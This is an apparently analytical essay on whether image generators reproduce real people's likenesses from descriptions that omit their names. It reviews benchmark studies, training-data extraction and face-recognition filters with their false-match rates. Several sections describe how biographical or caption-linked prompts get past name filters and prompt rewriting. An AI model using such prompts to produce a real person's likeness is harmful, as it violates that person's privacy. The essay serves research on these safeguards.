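People who know the target have an advantage in reproducing that person's face. *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes that people reliably identify familiar faces even in poor light or at a distance, but make many mistakes with strangers. A user trying to reproduce a colleague's face will know at once whether the latest picture is closer.

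Nobody seems to have measured how well this works with today's generators. Gizmodo's *Arizona Cops Are Now Using AI-Generated ‘Mugshots’ to Sketch Crime Suspects* reported that the Goodyear police had used ChatGPT to draw two suspects in 2025, and that neither picture had led to an arrest. Two cases are too few to judge by, and an arrest depends on much besides the picture.

### ImplicitBench, the first large test

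The term "implicit prompt" comes from *Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ImplicitBench, a set of more than 2,000 such prompts. Most concern violent or sexual content, and about 200 concern things like landmarks and logos. About 300 describe celebrities, roughly 30 from each of ten professions. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 wrote a short description of each celebrity without using their name.

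The team gave each description to six image models and generated four pictures with each. It then used ArcFace to compare every generated face with five pictures of the real person, and counted a similarity above a threshold as a success. These are the success rates for five of the professions:

| Model | Politicians | Actors | Athletes | Singers | Poets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
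| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Midjourney | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| DALL·E 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

Stable Diffusion XL produced the right politician from a description 78% of the time. DALL·E 3 did so 51% of the time, despite several safeguards against it. These rates are alarming if they are accurate. More famous people, measured by number of search results, were easier to produce. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower scores of the two DALL·E models to OpenAI's stricter privacy policies. That explanation is plausible for politicians, actors and singers, but DALL·E 2 had the highest score of all six models for athletes. Each profession included only about 30 people, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points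 in either direction, and many of the differences in the table may be noise.

A bigger reason for caution is that ImplicitBench mainly tests unique deeds and associated titles, and contains almost no evidence about physical descriptions. A table in the paper's appendix gives 20 of the celebrity descriptions, two for each profession. Nearly all of them are biographical, giving nationalities, offices, prizes and the titles of films, poems and songs. Only the one for Chaplin, with his hat and moustache, describes how the person looked. A description of Michael Jackson in the main text mentions his clothes, but it also gives his nickname, a dance move and an album.

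Many of the targets are also historical. Of the 20 people in the appendix table, 15 are dead, and six of those (Li Bai, Shakespeare, Newton, Mozart, Washington and Beethoven) died before the invention of photography. According to the paper, the team collected five "authentic photographs" of each celebrity, which is impossible for these six. The comparison pictures must have been paintings or engravings, often the same few widely reprinted portraits. A model that reproduces the standard portrait of Washington has learned a famous picture. This hardly breaches his privacy, and it tells us little about whether the model would produce a living person's likeness from a description.

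The measurement itself is loose. Yang and colleagues don't state the similarity threshold, and published thresholds for ArcFace vary enough that the same score could count as a match or a non-match. They also don't explain how they combined the results for the four pictures per prompt into one rate. If one matching picture was enough to count the prompt as a match, the rates would be higher than for single pictures. There was also no control group. Comparing a few hundred pictures of anonymous politicians and poets with the same reference portraits would have shown how often ArcFace produces false matches.

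In the paper's appendix, Yang and colleagues write that the models are "often unable to produce highly accurate images" of celebrities, though they sometimes produce similar ones. This is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 0.78, unless the threshold was low enough to count faces that most viewers wouldn't accept, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. ImplicitBench still shows that biography can lead a model to a famous face, and Yang and colleagues were right that filters for names would miss such prompts. They also proposed remedies, including a model trained to rewrite risky prompts.

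### What copyrighted characters add

Research on fictional characters began at about the same time and looked more closely at why this happens. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, tested 50 characters such as Batman, Pikachu and Elsa. When the prompt contained the character's name, the image model Playground v2.5 produced about 60% of them. With a 60-word description and no name, it still produced about 48%. Even the two-word prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

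Luxi He and colleagues call this indirect anchoring, and they looked for the words that cause it. In one method, they asked a language model for the keywords most typical of a character. In another, they chose words whose embeddings were close to the name's in the image model's text encoder. The most effective method was to count which words appeared most often with the name in LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures that developers have used to train image models. Five words chosen this way worked almost as well as the 60-word description, and twenty worked better.

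Whether a prompt produces the character therefore depends more on how often its words appeared with the character's name in captions than on how well they describe the character. This would also explain why film and song titles work for celebrities, since captions of press photographs often include these titles, while few captions mention details such as the width of a chin.

The study also shows the limits of removing a name. The researchers imitated the rewriting step in DALL·E 3, which turned "Mario" into a paragraph about a robust man with a bushy moustache, blue overalls and a red cap. Rewriting reduced the number of characters that appeared from 30 to 14 out of 50. The rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained more of the words that often accompany its name than the prompts that didn't. Combining rewriting with a list of things for the model to avoid, including the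 character's name, reduced the number to about four. But the system has to work out which character the user means before it can make such a list.

Unlike a real person, Mario wears the same clothes in every picture, and a costume is easy to describe. The result may therefore not carry over to faces, but a 2026 study allows a fairly direct comparison.

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 models in March 2026 with 155 characters and logos and 46 celebrities. Llama 3.1, a fairly small language model, wrote prompts describing the appearance of each in up to 30 words, up to 60 words or a list of keywords. A second model judged whether each picture contained anything recognisable. These prompts produced recognisable content about 27% to 48% of the time for characters and logos, and 7% to 8% of the time for celebrities.

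Refusals explain little of the gap, because on average the systems refused only 4% to 6% of the celebrity descriptions. The open model FLUX.1-dev refused none and still produced recognisable content for only 1% to 4% of them. Longer descriptions didn't help either, as the success rate was 8% for both lengths. This fits the arithmetic above, since another thirty words about piercing eyes and chiselled cheekbones add very few bits of information.

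Hoag and colleagues give two possible reasons. Their descriptions of celebrities were rather generic, and developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or made the models forget them. Better descriptions than Llama 3.1's might produce more likenesses from the same models. The descriptions also weren't purely physical, since the example for one actor mentions his nationality and profession. The judging model was mediocre, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.71. It also counted any recognisable content, so a logo on a jacket would count as a success for a celebrity prompt. The share of pictures that showed the described person may therefore be below 7%.

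The 78% from ImplicitBench is about ten times this figure, but the two studies used different models, people, thresholds and judges, so the ratio doesn't measure how much more effective deeds and titles are than looks. It is still plausible that they are more effective, because the caption counts and the experiments on human readers agree. A test that described the same living people once by biography and once by appearance would settle the question. The newer NAMESAKES study by Alper and colleagues doesn't do this, since it starts from names.

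### When the system works out who is meant

All of these tests used systems in which the image model had to get from the description to the face largely on its own. That takes two steps, and it helps to write them separately:

p(image | prompt) = Σ p(person | prompt) × p(image | person, prompt)

where the sum runs over the people whom the prompt might mean, with one extra term for nobody in particular. In an ordinary image model both factors come from the captioned training pictures. If no caption ever connected a deed with a face, the description fails, even if the model knows the face perfectly well by name.

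A system that can reason and search the web gets the first factor from a different source. In its April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0, OpenAI describes a "thinking mode" that can reason about a request and search the live web before making an image.

A prompt might ask for "the elder daughter of the first woman to win a Nobel Prize". Hardly any caption contains that phrase, so an older image model would probably draw Marie Curie herself or an anonymous woman in old-fashioned clothes. A reasoning model can work out step by step that the first woman to win was Marie Curie and that her elder daughter was Irène Joliot-Curie, then recall roughly what Irène looked like in the 1930s. It can give the image model her name or a good physical description, neither of which the user supplied.

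This lets many more descriptions of unique roles and deeds identify someone. The description no longer has to resemble a caption, and it can take several steps to work out. Search can also identify people who became known after the model's training ended, and people who are barely known at all, such as the holder of a minor local office. The second factor may still fail for them, depending on what the search returns, because the image model hasn't learned their faces. A written description of the person would help only a little, for the reasons given above, but if the image model received a photograph as a reference, it wouldn't need to have learned the face. OpenAI's card says that the system can integrate search data but doesn't say whether this includes photographs of people.

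Given a vague prompt, such as one for a famous pop star, a reasoning model might pick a real one as its example, or it might invent someone to avoid depicting a real person. Search helps least with a plain physical description, because no search engine can find one particular woman from the description "in her thirties with brown hair and green eyes".

The same ability is useful for safeguards. To steer the image model away from a character, He and colleagues first needed the character's name, and a reasoning system has often already worked out the name. If it passes the name to the prompt check, the implicit prompt becomes explicit, and the company can apply whatever rule it has for named people. If it passes on only a description of the person's looks, the check receives an implicit prompt again, and the person is harder to identify than from the user's original prompt because the biographical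 clues are gone.

In OpenAI's tests, which covered all kinds of violation, the prompt check caught 77.2% of the violating pictures in the ordinary mode but only 47.8% in thinking mode. Thinking mode also produced fewer violating pictures in the first place, in 6.7% of attempts compared with 22.0%, which OpenAI attributes to training that turns a harmful request into a safe one. The requests that still went wrong were presumably less obvious, so a check on the wording was more likely to miss them. After all checks, the share of attempts that ended in an uncaught violating picture was similar, at about 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in the ordinary mode.

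## Which faces image models have learned

A description can produce a real person's likeness only if the image model can draw that person and does so in response to words other than their name. Researchers have studied the first condition much more than the second.

### Copying a photograph and drawing a face

Early researchers tested whether image models copy their training pictures. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most-duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data. They then looked for groups of at least ten nearly identical images, since a model should rarely produce the same picture ten times unless it is copying one. Out of 175 million images, they recovered 94 training pictures by a strict measure of pixel distance, and 109 by eye. Most of the recovered pictures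 had at least 100 near-copies in the training data, and 58% had a recognisable person as the main subject.

Their definition of copying deliberately excludes new pictures of a recognisable person. When the team asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of a former US president by name, it produced a recognisable picture that wasn't close to any training photograph. This didn't count as memorization under their definition, although they noted that new pictures of real people could still harm privacy. The ability to produce such pictures is identity memorization. Copying depends heavily on repeats of one photograph, but a model can learn a face from many different photographs. A company that removes duplicate pictures from its training data may therefore stop most of the copying and still have a model that draws celebrities.

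### People in shop photographs

Copying still matters because it can lead to accidental likenesses. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) described partial copying, in which a model reproduces most of a training picture but changes one region. Newer systems did this too, even some whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

Online shops are a likely source of these pictures. A print-on-demand shop sells the same shirt in many designs, and its software pastes each design onto the same photograph of one person. A search for duplicates can miss these pictures because the shirts differ. But the image model still trains on the same face many times, with captions that all contain the product's name.

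*Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, the study of shop-title prompts mentioned earlier, used this pattern to recover pictures without access to the training data. The researchers collected 108 product phrases, mostly from archived shop pages, added a colour or pattern to each, and generated 11,400 images with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They recovered at least one shop picture with 43 of the phrases, and 67 different pictures in total. Many show only goods such as rugs and shower curtains, but several show real people, whom the researchers found in the shops' own photographs. Some images combined a tattoo from one photograph with hair from another, so it is debatable whether they show any particular real person.

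The researchers also found the phrases in about 0.18% of 7.13 million Midjourney prompts and 0.05% of 1.8 million Stable Diffusion prompts written by ordinary users. When they ran 35 of the shortest prompts, 15 produced a known shop picture. That rate probably overstates the problem, since short prompts leave more for the model to fill in, and not every shop picture contains a person. Newer models were less affected. Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux-Schnell and Midjourney 6.1 produced weaker or altered versions, and in one case little remained beyond a person in a familiar pose.

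These people had agreed to pose for a shop, and most of them aren't famous. A user can hardly target one of them without already knowing the photograph, so likenesses produced this way are mostly accidental.

### What models can draw when they get a name

The NAMESAKES study by Alper and colleagues tests how famous a person must be for a model to have learned their face. The team sampled 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia so that obscure people were well represented, and measured fame by the logarithm of page views. They also gave each person a fictitious counterpart by replacing each part of the name with a similarly spelled one. None of the altered names matched anyone in the roughly 190,000 Wikipedia entries they drew on.

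The team then generated four images of each named person with each of four open models. The models were SDXL-Base and Flux1-Dev, and their faster versions, SDXL-Turbo and Flux1-Schnell. The main measure, reference similarity, is the average ArcFace similarity between the four images and a real photograph of the person.

Reference similarity rose with fame, with a correlation between 0.36 and 0.53 depending on the model, so fame accounts for only 13% to 28% of the variation in similarity. The relationship may be loose partly because recent page views reflect current interest, whereas the models learned from photographs published years earlier.

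Reference similarity requires a photograph of the person. An auditor may not have one, and a worried individual may not want to upload one, so Alper and colleagues looked for signs of a learned face in the generated images alone. Their main probe is dispersion, which measures how much repeated images for one name differ:

D = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Here e₁ to eₖ are the face embeddings of the k images, each scaled to length 1, and ē is their average. Because the embeddings have length 1, the formula simplifies to D = (1 − 1/k)(1 − s), where s is the average similarity over all pairs of images. For example, four images with an average similarity of 0.6 have a dispersion of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Altered names had an average dispersion of 0.58 on SDXL-Base, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.23. So even invented faces for one name are somewhat alike, presumably because the name suggests a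 sex and an ethnicity.

The other probe takes the average face for a name and finds the most similar average face for any other name. A learned face should be distinctive, while invented faces tend to resemble those invented for other names.

| Model | R² | AUC, all names | AUC, more famous half | AUC, less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
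| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

R² is the share of the variation in reference similarity that the two probes together predict. AUC is the probability that a classifier using the probes ranks a randomly chosen real name above a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing gives 0.5. For SDXL-Base, the probes work very well on the more famous half.

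For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, which is about what guessing would give. The models apparently treated these people's names like fictitious ones, even though each person has a Wikipedia page with a photograph. This is good evidence that these four models can't produce the likeness of an ordinary private person from their name, since private people usually have fewer public photographs.

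SDXL-Base has probably learned a fair number of the people in the less famous half, since its separability score of 0.76 for them is well above guessing. Alper and colleagues describe this separability as low and consider these people unlikely to have been learned. Part of this separability could come from the altered names, since changing a few letters can also change the ethnicity that a name suggests.

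The probes and the reference similarity both depend on face recognition, so they share its weaknesses. When paid raters compared generated images of 100 of the celebrities with real photographs, their judgements correlated with reference similarity at 0.74 for White people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. The correlation was also lower for women (0.47) than for men (0.65). About three quarters of the people in the dataset are White, so the overall results describe White people best.

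A bigger limitation here is that every prompt contains a name, so the study measures only what a model can draw when the prompt identifies the person. A high score doesn't show that a description without the name could produce the same face.

A low score doesn't rule it out either. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the shop models' faces from the name of a product. Their own names probably appear in few captions, if any, so a test by name would miss them. The Flux models drew celebrities less faithfully than the SDXL models, and users have speculated that the developers rewrote captions or removed names from them. If so, the Flux models might still have learned some faces and linked them to other words. But FLUX.1-dev had a low success rate on descriptions of celebrities, as reported in the previous section, which suggests that this isn't common.

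### How many photographs it takes

Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated how many training pictures a model needs before it can draw a person by name. They did this by comparing different people within existing models. The direct method, training several models on different numbers of pictures of the same person, could have cost about $10 million by their estimate.

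"How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?" estimates how many pictures of each of 400 celebrities and 400 politicians were in the LAION training data. It then compares the training pictures with 1,000 images generated from each person's name. Similarity scores stayed near zero for the people with the fewest training pictures, then jumped as the number of pictures rose. The paper calls the number at which the scores jumped the imitation threshold, and it uses a change-detection algorithm to find it. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 234 pictures for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, it was 369 for politicians and 527 for celebrities.

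The threshold is an average, and individuals can differ a lot from it. One actress seemed to have only 172 pictures, but the model drew her well. Another 12,177 pictures used a different spelling of her name. Another woman had 706 pictures, but the model drew her badly, probably because she was alone in only six of them. Verma and colleagues think group photographs also explain why celebrities needed more pictures than politicians, who appeared alone about twice as often.

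The method assumes that every picture of a person contributes equally to learning the face, which these cases contradict, and that one person's face is as easy to learn as another's. As a check, 15 people rated images of 40 celebrities, half of them above the threshold, and the ratings agreed with the threshold for 82.5% of them. So "a few hundred" seems about right for these models, but the exact numbers don't mean much.

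The count includes only pictures whose captions mention the person. To pass the threshold, someone needs a few hundred public photographs captioned with their name, preferably with nobody else in the frame. Most private people have far fewer, even if their friends' albums contain thousands of unlabelled pictures of them.

The models are old, though, and newer ones may need fewer pictures. When Nasr and colleagues tested Imagen, a larger Google model, it copied 23 of the 1,000 most-duplicated training pictures, a far higher rate than Stable Diffusion's. They attributed the difference to Imagen's size and to longer training on a smaller dataset. The same factors could plausibly reduce the number of pictures a model needs to learn a face, although learning a face is different from copying a picture. Rewriting training captions without names could increase that number. Outsiders can't easily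 repeat the estimate for the main commercial models because their developers don't publish the training data.

### Looking for clusters without a name

Measuring dispersion requires only generated images, so one could in principle do it for any prompt, including an implicit one. This would be a more precise version of the earlier test with new seeds. Alper and colleagues tested only names, so what follows about how well this would work is an inference.

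The probe could miss a likeness if the same description produces different people in different images. Suppose two of four images show actor A and two show actor B. The two matching pairs have a similarity of 0.6, and the four mixed pairs have a similarity of 0. The average is 0.2, which gives a dispersion of 0.6, slightly more than the average for altered names. The probe would detect no likeness even though every image was one. A search for tight subgroups, like the one Nasr and colleagues used to find copies, would handle this case better than averaging over all pairs, but it needs many more images.

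False alarms are probably the bigger problem. A detailed description makes the faces alike whether or not the model has learned anyone who fits it, and many models also tend to reuse faces. In *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked current models for scenes with two to seven people and scored how varied the faces were across images. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 89.8, Google's Nano Banana 42.7, and the open model HiDream only 16.2. For a model like HiDream, similar faces would be weak evidence that it has learned a real person.

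Image models can also repeat whole pictures. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) found that Midjourney produces nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts that it apparently can't interpret. One such picture is a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

Comparison prompts would help distinguish a default face, which should turn up for many unrelated prompts, from a learned face, which should depend on particular words. The auditor could keep the physical description and replace a real film title or prize with an invented one, much as NAMESAKES replaces real names with altered ones. If the same face stops recurring, the real title or prize was probably prompting the model to produce it. If the face still recurs, it is more likely to be a default, or the physical description may be enough on its own to produce a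 learned face. Neither result would identify the person, so the auditor would still need a gallery or people who know the face.

### A mathematical bound, and why it is usually empty

Kothandaraman and Pytlarz (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that a model which imitates its training data closely enough must sometimes show the people in it. Let S be the set of all pictures in which a certain person is recognisable, and let α be the share of the training data that belongs to S. The distance between the model's output and the data is the total variation distance. To find it, one compares, for every possible set of pictures, how often the model's output falls in the set and how often the training data does, and takes the largest difference. If this distance is at most δ, the difference for the particular set S can't be larger than δ either:

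|P(S) − α| ≤ δ, and therefore P(S) ≥ α − δ

where P(S) is the probability that a generated image shows the person. If α is greater than δ and someone generates N independent images, the chance that none of them shows the person is at most (1 − α + δ)ᴺ. The chance that at least one does is therefore at least 1 − (1 − α + δ)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows.

The proof is correct, but the condition that α is greater than δ is very hard to meet. One of Verma and colleagues' example celebrities appears in about 90,000 of the 2.3 billion training pictures, which makes α about 0.00004, so δ would have to be even smaller. Total variation also limits how well any detector can tell generated images from training pictures. With equal numbers of both, the best possible detector is right (1 + δ)/2 of the time. If δ were below 0.00004, no detector could be right more than 50.002% of the time, and nobody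 has shown that a real image model comes close to this. With a more realistic δ, α − δ is negative, so the lower bound is trivially true because a probability can't be negative.

For a person with 300 pictures, α is about 0.00000013, and the bound is even further from being useful. But this doesn't mean the person is safe, because the bound describes random output from the whole model, and a prompt selects a tiny part of that output. The same celebrity might appear in nearly every image if the user types their name.

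The argument can also be applied to a single prompt. Here α is the person's share of the training pictures that fit the prompt, and δ is the distance between those pictures and the model's output for that prompt. If α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, each image has a probability of at least 0.1 of showing the person, and ten images have a probability of at least 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 of including at least one likeness.

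These numbers are only an illustration. A δ of 0.1 is still demanding, since the best detector would be right only 55% of the time, and at δ = 0.2 the bound again rules nothing out. A good overall fit also doesn't guarantee a good fit for each prompt. If the mix of prompts is the same in both, the overall distance is the average of the distances for each prompt, weighted by how common the prompt is, so the fit for a rare prompt can be very bad and barely change the average.

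The conditional version is still useful because it measures a person's share of the pictures that fit a given phrase. A pop star can be a tiny part of the whole dataset but a large part of those pictures, and so can an unknown shirt model whose photograph a shop has reused for every design.

### Do names and descriptions work separately?

*MagicNaming* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that descriptions may have little influence on whose face appears. SDXL's text encoder converts each piece of a prompt into numbers. The researchers took the numbers at the position of a celebrity's name and inserted them into another prompt. The celebrity appeared in the new scene, which otherwise stayed as described, and the face stayed the same when the rest of the prompt changed. They conclude that identity is located at the name and can be separated from the rest of the text.

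If that were true of all prompts, words about clothes, work and setting would do little to bring out a particular learned face, which would help explain why physical descriptions of celebrities had such low success rates in the previous section's tests. But the celebrity experiments always included a name. They show that a name can determine the face whatever else the prompt describes, but not what happens without one. The shop phrases and the biographical prompts in ImplicitBench show that other words sometimes determine the face when there is no name.

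*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a small single-author study, tested prompts describing one very famous film star, now dead. Words for her looks and her era, without her name, produced an approximate likeness in 9 of 111 images (8%) from Stable Diffusion 1.5, in the author's own judgement. The author then picked the best images, trained a small add-on to the model with them and repeated the process, which raised the rate to about 70% in the third round. By then the author's knowledge of her face was steering the results, so the 8% from the unmodified model is more relevant. The author adds that descriptions of less-documented people produce only approximate matches, but gives no numbers.

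Names and descriptions therefore seem largely separable in these models, except for people whose looks, works or surroundings often appear beside their names in captions.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a network that converts a photograph of any face into 16,384 numbers that are used in place of a name. With these numbers, SDXL could draw people whom it couldn't draw from their names. SDXL can evidently draw many faces that it doesn't connect with any name, as long as the input specifies which face to draw. A sentence about someone's hair and eyes contains far less information about the face than these numbers do, so the result doesn't suggest that a description in words could replace them.

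### Whom a description can reach

Famous people are the main group whose likeness a model can produce without a name or photo in the prompt, because the model has likely learned their faces and captions connect those faces with words a user can type. Even for them, a purely physical description will usually fail to produce a likeness.

The number of people this includes is hard to estimate. Zhao and colleagues found 810,000 usable pictures of 42,000 celebrities in LAION-5B, with at least five of each person. The lower of the two thresholds for the model trained on that dataset is 369 pictures per person, so those pictures could be enough for at most about 2,200 of the celebrities. The researchers' cleaning removed an unknown number of pictures, so the real number is higher, perhaps by several times. For models of that generation, a total in the thousands or tens of thousands seems more plausible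 than one in the millions.

Less famous people, such as minor actors and regional politicians, may appear in a few hundred captioned photographs. Some models can probably draw them by name. To work without the name, a description would have to include something that captions mention for them and few others, such as the title of a little-known film. There are no good tests of this group.

Image models can reproduce the faces of people whose pictures are heavily duplicated in the training data, whether or not those people are famous. Most of the evidence comes from older models, and these likenesses are usually accidental.

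There is no good evidence that image models can produce a likeness of just anyone from a description. A model most likely hasn't learned the face of an ordinary private person, so a likeness would have to come from chance, from a user who knows the person and corrects the picture over many turns, or from a photograph that the system finds on the web. This conclusion is fairly secure for the open models in these studies, but less so for the large commercial models, whose training data is secret. It might not hold at all for a model trained on a social network's labelled photographs of its users.

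## Detecting a real person in a generated image or video

Nobody has a complete list of the faces a large image model can draw, so a company that wants to catch likenesses of real people has to check the finished images. It can use a classifier trained on a fixed list of celebrities, an embedding search against a gallery of known faces, or a multimodal language model (a chat model that accepts images). All three wrongly flag some faces, and none can identify a private person whose face it has never been given.

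### How the detectors work

To build a classifier, engineers collect many photographs of each celebrity on a list and add photographs of other people under the label "nobody on the list". They then train a network to assign the right label. When a new picture arrives, the software crops out each face, and the network gives every label a score z. A formula called softmax converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

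p(k) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the list has two actors, and a face scores 4 for actor A, 1 for actor B and 2 for nobody. The shares are 0.84, 0.04 and 0.11, so a check that blocks at 0.8 would stop the picture, and one that blocks at 0.9 would let it through. Classifiers are fast, but engineers have to retrain at least part of the network whenever they add someone to the list. Because the shares have to add up to 1, a stranger who looks unlike anyone in the "nobody" photographs can also get a high share for a celebrity.

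An embedding search separates learning to compare faces from the list of people to look for:

1. The company computes a face embedding from one or more photographs of each protected person and stores it in the gallery.
2. The software finds each face in the generated picture, straightens it and computes its embedding with the same network.
3. It compares that embedding with every entry in the gallery.
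4. If the highest similarity reaches the threshold, it reports a match.

Adding a person takes only a photograph, but the scores are easy to misread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests face recognition algorithms, warns in its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) that a similarity score is not a probability, so 0.48 doesn't mean a 48% chance of a match. A company also has to set the threshold again when it updates its network.

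A multimodal language model can answer questions about a picture, such as whether it shows a recognisable real person. It can also read the user's request, which helps with implicit prompts because a moderate facial resemblance is stronger evidence when the prompt lists the same person's achievements. OpenAI built such a filter for its video generator Sora in 2024, using a customised GPT model that received the prompt, any uploads and the output together. It used the filter for deceptive content and third-party material. Making a video takes several seconds anyway, so such checks needn't keep the user waiting.

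A language model is sensitive to leading questions and may name someone because of a costume. It also has no similarity threshold that engineers can adjust in small steps. Some developers have trained their chat models to decline to identify real people from their faces, and they would have to undo that training for this purpose.

Google Cloud's documentation doesn't explain which method its celebrity filter uses to recognise people. It describes the filter as detecting "a photorealistic representation of a celebrity", which suggests that cartoons pass. One code covers "celebrity or child", so a developer who receives it can't tell which the filter found. The image model may also refuse by itself, and the developer then gets an ordinary text reply instead of a code.

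Google Cloud rejects photorealistic depictions of prominent people in its video model Veo unless the customer's project is on an allowlist. Some such list is necessary because a face doesn't show whether the person has given permission. Xerost, the firm whose reference photos Google's filter blocked, says it has a signed licence from the artist, and better face recognition would not have helped it.

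### How often the check flags an innocent face

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that one comparison wrongly declares two different people to be the same. An innocent face, meaning one that shows nobody in the gallery, has to avoid a false match with all N protected people. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that it fails to do so is

P(flag) = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If the false match rate f is one in a million per comparison, a check against 10,000 protected people flags about 1% of faces that depict none of them, and a check against a million flags 63%.

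To find out how many flags are right, one also needs the share of generated faces that truly match someone. Suppose it is one in 1,000 and the check's recall is 90%. Out of a million generated faces, 1,000 are true matches, of which the check catches 900. The other 999,000 are innocent:

| Protected people | Innocent faces flagged | Wrong flags | Right flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
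| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9,940 | 900 | 8.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | 631,500 | 900 | 0.14% |

So even with the smaller gallery, about eleven out of twelve flags are mistakes. For half the flags to be correct, the company would need a false match rate of about one in 11 million for the smaller gallery and one in 1.1 billion for the larger, without losing any recall.

A false match rate of one in a million is realistic for good algorithms on good photographs. Patrick Grother of NIST uses it in a talk to plot how algorithms have improved. The rate may be higher for generated faces, because many models favour a few default faces, and if one of these resembles a celebrity, the check will flag it repeatedly. The chance of a false match also rises with the number of people in a picture. At this rate, with 10,000 protected people, about 5% of pictures showing five people who are not protected would get at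 least one flag.

The independence assumption matters more for the large gallery. Suppose nine tenths of innocent faces never cause a false match, while the remaining tenth, which have rather ordinary features, cause ten per million comparisons. The average is still one in a million. With 10,000 protected people, the check still flags about 1% of innocent faces. With a million, it flags only about 10%, because the false matches are concentrated in that tenth of faces, each of which tends to match many people. The 63% figure is therefore probably too high for a real system with that average rate, although 10% would still be unusable.

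NIST gives a similar warning about the formula. Some algorithms don't compare the new face with every entry separately. They may adjust each score according to the rest of the gallery, or use an index to skip most comparisons, and some of them keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows. A company that uses such an algorithm has to measure the rate on its own gallery.

The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on which pictures the company checks. If one face in ten were a true match, as might happen among requests that a prompt check had already marked as suspicious, 91% of the flags from the smaller gallery would be correct.

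A better approach, at least for implicit prompts, may be to combine two detectors. A language model could read the prompt and list, say, the 20 people the prompt fits best, and the embedding search would compare the generated face only with theirs. At the same false match rate, the check would wrongly flag about 20 of the 999,000 innocent faces. If the right person were always among the 20, 98% of the flags would be right. Nobody seems to have published a test of this approach, and it wouldn't catch a learned face that appears when the prompt doesn't describe anyone in particular. For those cases the company still needs the full gallery, perhaps limited to the few thousand people whose faces its model most often produces.

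### Whose pictures the check blocks by mistake

False match rates can differ greatly between groups, which a single overall rate doesn't show. In 2019, NIST published its first study of these differences, covering nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. The differences persist. In results published in December 2025, one algorithm matched photographs of two different Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons, and photographs of two different Nigerian women over 65 about once in 72.

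With these rates in the formula above, a check against a gallery of 100 young Polish men would flag about 0.6% of innocent generated faces of that description, while a check against 100 Nigerian women over 65 would flag about 75% of innocent faces like theirs. The threshold in that test was much looser than one false match per million. A stricter threshold would reduce both figures but wouldn't necessarily bring them closer together.

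NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that false matches arise mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and that they occur even in pristine photographs. One likely cause is that developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from a group, so it hasn't learned to tell members of that group apart. False match rates are generally higher for African and Asian faces, for women, and for the old and very young.

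The gap in false alarms between demographic groups depends heavily on the algorithm. When NIST searched a gallery of border photographs, one algorithm produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, and this difference explains a factor of about three, leaving a factor of about 60. With another algorithm, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women.

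An image generator's celebrity filter could therefore block a user who wants an invented grandmother in Lagos much more often than one who wants a young man in Warsaw. The user probably wouldn't know why, and rewording the prompt might not help. How often this happens also depends on who is in the gallery. A gallery with hardly any elderly African women would cause few false matches for that user, but it would also leave those women without protection. Adding them would increase wrongful blocks of images showing people who look like them.

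A group that is a minority in the gallery can still get most of the false matches. NIST illustrates this with a hypothetical gallery of 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where a comparison is 100 times as likely to produce a false match for women as for men. In 1,000 searches for each sex, about 200 women and 8 men get a false match.

The institute recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest error rate. That is sensible, but a stricter threshold for everyone makes the check miss more real likenesses in all groups. NIST notes that a face recognition system usually can't adapt its threshold to the person in the photograph. A generator could in principle do so, because it has the prompt, but it would have to sort faces by age and ethnicity, and many users would reasonably object to that. It is better to choose an algorithm whose error rates differ little between groups.

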